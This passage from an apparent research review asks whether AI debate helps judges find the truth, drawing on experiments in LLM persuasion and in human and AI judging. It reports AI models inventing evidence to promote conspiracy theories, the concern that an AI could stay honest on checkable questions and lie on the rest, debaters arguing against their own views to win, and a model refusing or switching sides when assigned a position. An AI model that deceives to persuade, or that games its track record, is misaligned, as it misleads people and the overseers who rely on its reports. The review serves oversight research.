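| Original, 1990 | 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 25 points |
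| Replication, first round | Just after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 4 points |
| Replication, second round | 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 16 points |

The effect is therefore real, but smaller than it first seemed, and it depends on timing. The two rounds differed both in how long people waited before describing the face and in how long they waited afterwards, so they can't show which delay matters. In the original study, people who had described the robber more often picked the wrong man and more often said he wasn't there. In the replications, only the second error increased. Describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it later, according to *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*.

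For debate, it may matter more that a good description is weak evidence of a good memory. *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* reports that the relationship between describing a face and recognising it is small at best, possibly because people describe distinctive features but recognise the face as a whole. A judge who compares two witnesses' descriptions is then mostly testing how well they describe a face rather than how well they recognise it, and would learn more by giving both of them a line-up. An honest witness who would have picked the right man may describe him no better than a liar who has seen a photograph.

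### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

A line-up works because someone already knows which photograph shows the suspect. In most cases where the judge needs help, nobody has a known answer to check against, so the judge has to decide whether to believe an expert who can't explain their answer.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had studied experts who use it well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that they largely agreed. An intuition deserves trust if the expert works in an environment with regular cues to what will happen, and has had enough practice with prompt feedback to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but picking stocks and making long-range political forecasts don't. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition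 is sound, because people can feel sure without having learned anything.

In one of their examples, nurses caring for premature babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew out a list of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So a skilled interviewer can help people put some tacit knowledge into words by working from cases, although this takes far longer than a short debate.

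Another example is a physician who was sure he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. He had plenty of experience and feedback, but all of it was misleading.

The curator probably falls between the nurses and the stock pickers. Genuine Rembrandts share regularities, and she has seen a great many of them. But when a forgery fools her, it stays on the wall and she never learns that she was wrong. Her judgement deserves more weight on pictures whose origin later documents or chemical tests have settled.

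### Track records and wagers

An expert's record on such settled cases can substitute for reasons. Suppose her unexplained judgements are right 80% of the time, and she gets 16 of 20 test cases right. Someone who guessed would do that well only 0.6% of the time. An expert who is right 60% of the time would need about 100 cases to show her skill, and a guesser would still match her expected score of 60 nearly 3% of the time.

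The test cases have to resemble the case at hand, and someone other than the expert has to choose them, since an expert who picks which past successes to show is disclosing evidence selectively. AI raises a worse problem, because a system that can tell which questions people are able to check might keep a perfect record by answering those honestly while lying about the others.

A judge also can't use a track record to decide a debate between two copies of one model, because both copies have the same record. The record can show that the model's sincere judgement is usually right, but the judge still doesn't know which copy is stating that judgement and which was assigned to argue against it.

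A wager could help the judge tell the debaters apart if the truth sometimes comes out later. Suppose winning the verdict is worth one point, auditors eventually establish the truth in one case out of 20, and a debater who bet on the wrong answer then loses 25 points. If both debaters are 90% sure that Alice is right, Alice expects to lose 0.125 points by betting and Bob expects to lose 1.125. Alice accepts the wager, but Bob refuses because his expected loss is more than the verdict is worth. The judge can rule against whoever refuses, without hearing any reasons.

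The wager reveals only what the debaters believe. If they share a mistaken belief, the debater arguing for the true answer will refuse the bet. Because of Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, the judge would also want a record of how such bets have turned out on similar questions. If nobody will ever establish the truth, neither debater risks anything by betting. Settling the bet by the judge's verdict wouldn't solve this, because the bet would then show only how persuasive each debater expects to be.

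### Chains and clusters

People who make decisions for a living often rely on evidence that is both diffuse and hard to state. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this habit in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking puts everything into one model and accepts its conclusion (if A, B and C hold, then X). Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight given to any uncertain one.

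Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space colonisation. In his illustration of sequence thinking, the donor estimates lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces the estimates to account for doubt. Two deductions of 50% leave the vaccine charity with 25% of its original estimate. Successive deductions of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave the space charity with 0.0125%. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily could be with trillions of future lives at stake. A cluster thinker gives the speculative calculation limited weight, however large its result, and so chooses the vaccine charity for its better organisation, expert support and track record.

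He argues that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one bad number can ruin a long calculation. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death, which multiplies the probabilities of ten propositions that Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely. If the true probability of one of them is one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the result is worthless.

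But Karnofsky finds cluster thinking much harder to explain. Many of his own rules of thumb come from experiences that he can't easily examine or share. When asked for a reason, an intelligent cluster thinker may offer one rather unconvincing consideration out of the many that produced her judgement, or she may say that she sees no flaw in an argument but still gives it little weight.

Karnofsky was writing about decisions and discussion, not judged debates, but his contrast suggests a serious objection to debate. A debater with an explicit chain of reasoning can lay out every step and challenge the opponent to find the mistake. A cluster thinker can't name a specific mistake, so she loses under Christiano's rule that an unchallenged claim stands, even if she is right that arguments of this kind usually fail. If explicit chains are easier to defend and clusters of evidence are more often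 right, debate favors the less reliable kind of case.

The best answer is that the rules can make fragility itself a ground for losing, so a judge can reject a chain of argument even when nobody has found the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does this for other reasons, by limiting sensitivity. With the limit set at 4, the judge would hear a case that needs a majority of 99 separate findings and has 66, but would reject a chain that needs all ten of its premises.

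Much of a cluster is also easier to state than the objection implies. Karnofsky came to take the case for helping the poorest countries more seriously when he learned, among other things, that people he respected mostly agreed with it, that charities there had better evidence, and that aid agencies had been responsible for eradicating smallpox. A debater can state each of these points in a sentence, and an opponent can dispute it. Karnofsky advises anyone arguing with a cluster thinker to reduce the uncertainty in an argument and add independent support, because showing that it has no visible flaw won't be enough. A judge could hold debaters to the same standard.

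How much weight each perspective deserves is still hard to put into words. To decide, the judge again has to rely on a track record, this time of how well each kind of evidence, rather than each person, has predicted similar outcomes.

A limit on fragile arguments also holds back some that are right. Karnofsky values sequence thinking for producing ideas that contradict conventional wisdom, and thinks the world needs more of it. He first dismissed several ideas he now considers extremely important, including the benefits of letting people move abroad to work, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He changed his mind when he saw how thoroughly other people had researched the links. A debater with a true but unfamiliar argument would have to do that research before the debate, or lose to an opponent who only pointed out how many links there were.

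## Is the same advocate more persuasive when the claim is true?

Researchers can test whether truth alone helps an advocate by removing the opponent and comparing how far true and false claims move listeners. If listeners resist false claims that no one rebuts, a judge has some protection against the false side even when the true side argues badly. Otherwise, all of that protection has to come from the opponent.

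### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. An AI, randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, then discussed it with each participant by text. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI that argued against a theory was nearly always on the true side.

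The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data make a truth advantage of more than about one point unlikely. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against them.

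Very large changes of mind were less evenly balanced. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The scale may explain some of this difference, because participants began at 55 on average and more of them probably had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40. Costello and colleagues found the same imbalance with other models in the fourth experiment.

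### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but now raised it by only 4.6. A separate AI with web access checked the factual claims in all three experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief |
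|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

Part of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 came from the AI changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, often because it started by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations and rose by between seven and eight points in the rest. By a rough calculation, a little over half of the drop came from weaker persuasion and the rest from the AI changing sides.

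An AI that argues for a false theory with accurate claims has to present the facts that support the theory and leave out those that don't. This can be quite persuasive. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. So the accuracy instruction probably did more than remove falsehoods. It may also have made the AI argue less forcefully.

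Costello and colleagues also looked only at theories that the AI was willing to argue for under the accuracy instruction. Arguing against these theories moved people about three points further than arguing for them. This is the closest the experiments come to showing an advantage for truth itself, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers label the whole third experiment exploratory.

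In the fourth experiment, four newer models were again allowed to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. xAI's Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. Averaged over these three models, both effects were about 20 points. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to argue for a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points. Including GPT-5.2 in the average would therefore make the true position appear to have an advantage because one model didn't argue for the theories as instructed.

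Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they report believing.

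### Sure and unsure listeners

The researchers chose all of these participants because they were unsure about their theory. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this choice matters a lot. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Each success rate below is the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

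In one experiment, participants had been about 90% confident of their answers on average. The adviser was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Adviser | Success when arguing for the true answer | Success when arguing for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

The gap for human advisers is large. The gap for GPT-5 fell just short of statistical significance, although the data can't establish that the two gaps differ. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues used the questions that participants were least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The adviser, an older model called GPT-4.5, had no advantage when arguing for true answers, succeeding 76% of the time with them and 82% with false ones.

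Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all their experiments and estimated that the AI's success rate is about one percentage point higher when it argues for the truth to a listener who is 50% confident, and about 17 points higher when the listener is 90% confident. The advantage grows mainly because listeners who start with the right answer are harder to persuade when they are more confident. As confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer falls from 82% to 60%, while its chance of correcting listeners who start with the wrong answer falls only from 83% to 77%.

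People who were confident and right were probably protected because they tended to know something about the subject, and a false argument conflicted with what they knew. Confidence alone can't explain the protection, because people who were wrong could be confident too. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

That explanation fits another result. Some participants had no conversation and only read a message stating which answer was correct. They switched 25% of the time when the message was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations about similar questions, the rates were 81% and 48%. So participants' own knowledge apparently helped them reject a false answer only after they heard an explanation for it. The size of the gap in conversations is uncertain, though, because each adviser in the comparison was either always right or always wrong.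 In participants' first conversations, the rates were 65% and 59%, too close to tell apart.

### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in those experiments earned nothing extra for being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz, and paid human persuaders for getting them to give a particular answer. Some quiz takers talked to a human persuader, others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024), and a control group worked alone.

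| Who tried to persuade the quiz taker | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude changed quiz takers' accuracy more when it argued for wrong answers than for right ones. Compared with people who worked alone, who got 70.2% right, those who heard Claude argue for wrong answers scored 15.1 points lower, and those who heard it argue for right answers scored 12.2 points higher. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. Quiz takers gave Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, mostly because people tended to choose the right answer even without help.

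Quiz takers follow true advice far more often than false advice, but a simple model shows that this raw gap could come entirely from what they already know, with the persuader gaining nothing from being right. In the model, 40% of quiz takers know the answer to a typical question and never change their minds, and the other 60% guess, so they are right 70% of the time on their own. To match the results in the table, Claude must persuade 71% of the guessers when it argues for the right answer and 75% when it argues for the wrong one. Human persuaders must persuade about 63% in both cases.

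Real quiz takers aren't so neatly divided, and some who know an answer can be talked out of it. Liu and colleagues point out that because about 70% of answers were right at the start, accuracy had less room to rise than to fall, so comparing the changes in percentage points may understate how well the true side did. The same limitation applies to their follow-up with DeepSeek v3, which raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones.

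A persuader who lies may lose some credibility over repeated interactions. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's false advice with each new question, while their response to its true advice hardly changed. Jones and colleagues found that listeners often need to be told when the persuader was wrong. When participants learned the right answer after every conversation, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 61% of the time on the next question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the rates were 89% and 90%, respectively.

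### More claims, true or not

If unsure listeners can't easily tell a true case from a false one, something else must persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of information matters a lot. They compared AI systems with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, all trying to change people's views on British policy questions by text. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, although the debaters chose the questions and prepared for about eight hours.

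The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and the average number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

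This study suggests that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. However, a comparison of 13 groups can't prove that adding claims causes persuasion, and the study can't measure a truth advantage directly because policy positions aren't true or false in the way that quiz answers are.

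A persuader who is free to invent facts never runs out of claims. This would help explain why GPT-4o could argue as strongly for conspiracy theories as against them. When two copies of one model debate, neither has an advantage in speed or volume. But a human opponent would have little chance of answering 37 claims as they arrived.

Style is a less certain explanation for AI's success. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage over people to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely", but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer of these words than people did in the policy conversations and was still more persuasive.

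Some evidence that truth has an advantage comes from short written messages. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants, using messages written by people and by language models. According to PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, the results suggest that people don't prefer falsehood when social media algorithms and bots aren't involved. But Fay and colleagues tested the effect of how true a message seemed, so a falsehood that readers thought was true could have the same advantage.

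### Arguing for what one believes

The human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had already answered every question themselves, so the results can separate arguing for a false claim from arguing for a claim the adviser doesn't believe.

| Answer the adviser defended | Success when it matched the adviser's earlier answer | Success when it contradicted the adviser's earlier answer |
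|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

Advisers who were sincerely wrong did only moderately worse than those who were sincerely right, and that difference could be due to chance. Advisers who had known the right answer and had to argue against it had the lowest rate, 26%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it mentally or socially difficult to make a good case for something they think is false. In 9.1% of all conversations with human advisers, the adviser failed to argue for the assigned answer, and the researchers kept these conversations in their main results.

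Discomfort with insincerity doesn't explain the 74%, though, because those advisers were also contradicting their earlier answer, and they did best of all. They may have changed their minds once they had to think about the right answer, and then been able to explain it to someone making the mistake they had just made. This is weak evidence, since each figure in the table rests on only about 30 conversations. In another comparison, advisers defending the truth did about equally well whether they had first answered the question wrong (57%) or right (55%).

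AI advisers gave in less often than people, and GPT-5 never openly conceded in 702 conversations. In the conversations where the adviser's track record couldn't affect the comparison, AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones across all the experiments. When Jones and colleagues removed the few conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall advantage for true answers fell just below statistical significance, but it depended slightly more on the listener's confidence. So concessions explain some of the average advantage, but not why listeners who were confident and right resisted persuasion.

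Carro and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models also argue better for what they believe. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which each model's view stayed the same when the wording changed. Each model then argued for its own view and for the opposite one to a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for their own view, both in debates and in consultancy.

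Oddly, when Carro and colleagues had another model compare arguments by the same debater, it generally found those against the debater's own view clearer, more relevant and better supported. So the debaters weren't just making a weak case for views they rejected. They were also willing to argue against their own view when they could choose a side and expected the judge to prefer the opposing one.

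The judge's opinions may explain why the better arguments lost. In consultancy, about 78% of the verdicts on a given question went the same way, regardless of which model argued or which side it took. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so the judge may often have agreed with the debater's own view from the start. The study had no human judges. Its questions also had no established answers, so the results concern the effect of a debater believing its position, not of the position being true.

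### Truth, honesty or knowledge

Most of the advantage in these experiments seems to come from what listeners already know. The advantage is small or absent among people who are unsure, and it grows mainly because people who are confident and right resist arguments for the false claim. What listeners already know can also account for nearly all of the raw gap in the quiz. Informed listeners can reject the reasons a persuader gives for a falsehood, while uninformed listeners only gain more reasons to believe it.

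Reluctance to deceive also makes some persuaders less persuasive when the claim is false. The clearest examples are GPT-5.2's refusals and GPT-4o's changes of side under the accuracy instruction. Reluctance probably also contributes to the poor results of human advisers who knew they were defending a wrong answer. Claude, Grok and Gemini showed little of it when they had permission to invent evidence.

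There is less evidence that truth helps when the listener knows nothing and the persuader is unscrupulous. The three-point difference under the accuracy instruction is one sign of an advantage, and the larger number of dramatic changes of mind may be another. The advantage seems to appear when persuaders are forbidden to invent evidence, presumably because fewer good facts support a false conclusion. In practice, someone would have to enforce that rule.

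This is awkward for scalable oversight, because a judge who needs help from debaters will often be unsure of the answer. The advantage may also shrink as persuaders improve. Jones and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues, who found that stronger debaters gained less from being right when they argued as consultants.

### What an opponent could change

Irving and colleagues assumed that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but an experiment with a single advocate can't test this. Suppose someone heard GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory and then, separately, against it. If the two effects simply added up, belief would rise by 13.6 points, fall by 12.1 and end up about where it started. Debate does better than this only if replies weaken the false case more than the true one.

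The corrections at the end of each experiment by Costello and colleagues hint that true replies can be powerful. After the AI had argued for a theory, another AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the fourth, participants who had heard the case against their theory also had a correcting conversation, and it didn't undo the effect of the first.

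A debate would be harder for the true side than this correction was. The correcting AI could read the first AI's instructions, and the researchers had already told participants who heard the case for the theory that they had probably been misled. The correcting AI was also looking for false claims, not trying to win participants back to a false conclusion. In a debate, the false side would answer the correction, and nobody would tell the audience which side was false.

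An opponent could even remove an advantage that a lone advocate has. Jones and colleagues found that human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the true answer. One told the listener that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". With no opponent present, such mistakes often had no consequences, but an opponent defending the wrong answer could correctly point them out.

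## When two sides argue before a judge, how often does the true side win?

Experiments with two debaters come closer to testing whether a lie is easier to refute than to tell, because an opponent can answer false claims. The debaters were people or ready-made AI models that nobody had trained on judges' verdicts. The true side won from about half to more than nine in ten of its debates, depending largely on what the judge already knew and what evidence the judge could check.

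### Quoting a text the judge can't see

In the earliest studies, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn each in one study and two in another. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters who could quote from a story the judge hadn't read, and accuracy improved. The improvement disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

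Khan and colleagues then got debate to work with AI debaters. Again, the debaters could see a story that the judge could not. Over three rounds, one argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A program marked every quotation that matched the story, and judges knew to trust only those. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write each speech up to 16 times and another model pick the version most likely to win.

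| Judge | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human and AI judges both gained 28 points from debate. With a consultant alone, people gained 18 points, even though the consultant was wrong half the time, while AI judges gained only six. People therefore got most of their gain from verified quotations and one untrustworthy advocate. Adding an opponent gained them another ten points, compared with 22 for the AI judges.

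If the true side wins 76% of debates between two copies of one model, it has a lead of about 200 points on the chess-style scale described earlier. In a tournament of 20 AI debaters, the true side's lead was larger for more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, those arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones, and judges became less accurate.

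The human judges' mistakes suggest why skill favoured the true side in debate. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the usual cause was a weak case from the true side, often because it had chosen poor quotations. A better debater on the true side can fix this by finding the passage that settles the question, but there is often no such passage for the false side to find.

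This explanation depends on the quotations being real. The researchers point out that if the judge had no way to verify them, the false side could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. They also warn that the results may not carry over to deceptive models, because the models they used had been through training that encourages honesty.

### Questions with nothing hidden

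Hiding the story from the judge is a rather artificial handicap, because a judge who could read it would hardly need the debaters. GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the text. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried nine sets of questions, and hid an article from the judge in only three. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and college-level questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and most of the judges were weaker models.

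Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better with debate than alone, and better still if they could read the article. On the other questions, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage over answering alone, or none. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate "always led to more accuracy" in this study, but that is true only in comparison with consultancy.

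The same article quotes Geoffrey Irving asking, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the reading experiments, the debaters knew what the story said and could prove it with a quotation. A debater who is better at algebra has to get the judge to follow the algebra, and a judge who could follow it might not have needed help. The researchers' less pessimistic explanation is that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task.

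They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced judges equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also accepted right answers somewhat less often because some of the opponent's attacks on them worked.

### Judges who begin with a false belief

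People often have an opinion before they hear a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 68 people in the United States, half of whom shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of it. They judged 121 factual claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with sources to cite, and judges could question them between rounds.

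Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and judges with mainstream views. With a consultant, the sceptics' accuracy rose by five points, from 59% to 64%, so for them the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Mainstream judges became less accurate with a consultant, falling from 63% to 56%. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of a right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the sceptics.

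Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were likely to have weaker opinions. Their 2026 experiments, with 507 people, covered ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each person judged one question, which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short speeches each. The debates used no hidden text or verified quotations, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

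In one debate, the true side said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and pointed out that Concorde had carried paying passengers. The false side said that research had shown such aircraft to be unworkable, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this immediately, but any other judge has to decide which debater is making things up.

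Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people who talked to a consultant. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the effect. Another 232 people, who read the same kind of debates before going on to discuss them with others, improved less. Across all 324, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The 92 also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

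The published percentages from both studies make it possible to work out how many judges switched in each direction.

| Claims and format | Began wrong and switched to right | Began right and switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Science and technology, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
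| Science and technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In these two studies, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who began with the wrong answer. It did better overall only because it misled far fewer of the judges who began with the right answer. The opponent therefore helped mainly by keeping judges from being persuaded of something false.

The table also shows that, in debate, the true side won over wrong judges two or three times as often as the false side won over right ones. The COVID-19 study found this advantage even when it grouped judges by their starting confidence, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from wrong judges being less sure of themselves. After a debate, 62% of the least confident wrong judges switched to the right answer, and 12% of the least confident right judges switched away from it. Among the most confident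 judges, the figures were 33% and 13%.

So the true side had an advantage even when starting confidence was roughly equal, but truth may not have been the only cause. Judges who were right may have known relevant facts, which confidence doesn't measure. In the COVID-19 study, the debaters' sources probably favoured the true side too, since the researchers took the claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Models trained to be truthful may also argue falsehoods badly. Carro and colleagues tried to limit this by requiring each debater to keep to one general position, because they feared that both would otherwise move towards the truth and make the same argument in different words.

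Even with these advantages, the true side won only about 59% of the science debates and 70% of the COVID-19 debates, compared with 88% in the reading experiment, where people judged debates with verified quotations. That experiment also had more practised judges, so the quotations can't explain the whole difference. Its researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well.

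Judges' confidence is some guide to which verdicts to trust. In the reading experiment, after debates without questions from the judge, people were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In the science experiment, judgements with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The COVID-19 judges were more overconfident. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error of their stated confidence, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

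### AI judges

If a weaker AI could judge as well as a person, debate would be much cheaper to use. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o chose the correct answer after 69.8% of debates, about as often as people did. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants and shared that information with the debaters.

Carro and colleagues got much less consistent results with the same science questions that people had judged.

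| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The true side won 96% of its debates with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, but nearly all of that came from the judge's prior knowledge. Gemma, a very small model, started with a fair amount of knowledge but did no better than chance after the debate. Good arguments for each answer apparently reduced its confidence in its prior knowledge without helping it choose between the answers.

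The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 a little further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy went from 91% to 93% with a true belief and from 13% to 8% with a false one. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that stayed wrong may have been unpersuaded or may just have been following the instruction to keep its assigned view.

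Some AI judges discussed the debate in panels before giving a final answer. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% versus 18% in panels of three, and 17% versus 9% in panels of seven). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

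This result is only a weak challenge to debate and is better evidence against panels of identical judges. When the researchers allowed for how confident the judges were, the difference could have been due to chance. They also acknowledge that judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more faithfully. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and wrong minorities gave in more often. A judge outvoted by copies of itself also faces pressure that a debater with one opponent does not.

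A simple vote worked better for human judges. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

### A critic who is allowed to agree

In the studies discussed so far, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a format that doesn't require this. One AI, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

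The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the judge could see each problem and solution in full. The researchers scored judges out of 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly even if most solutions were right. They also had another AI read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a correct verdict came from the judge's own checking.

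| Debaters and judge | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

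Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. In those first three, the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by seven to ten percentage points, while the share that rejected a correct one hardly changed.

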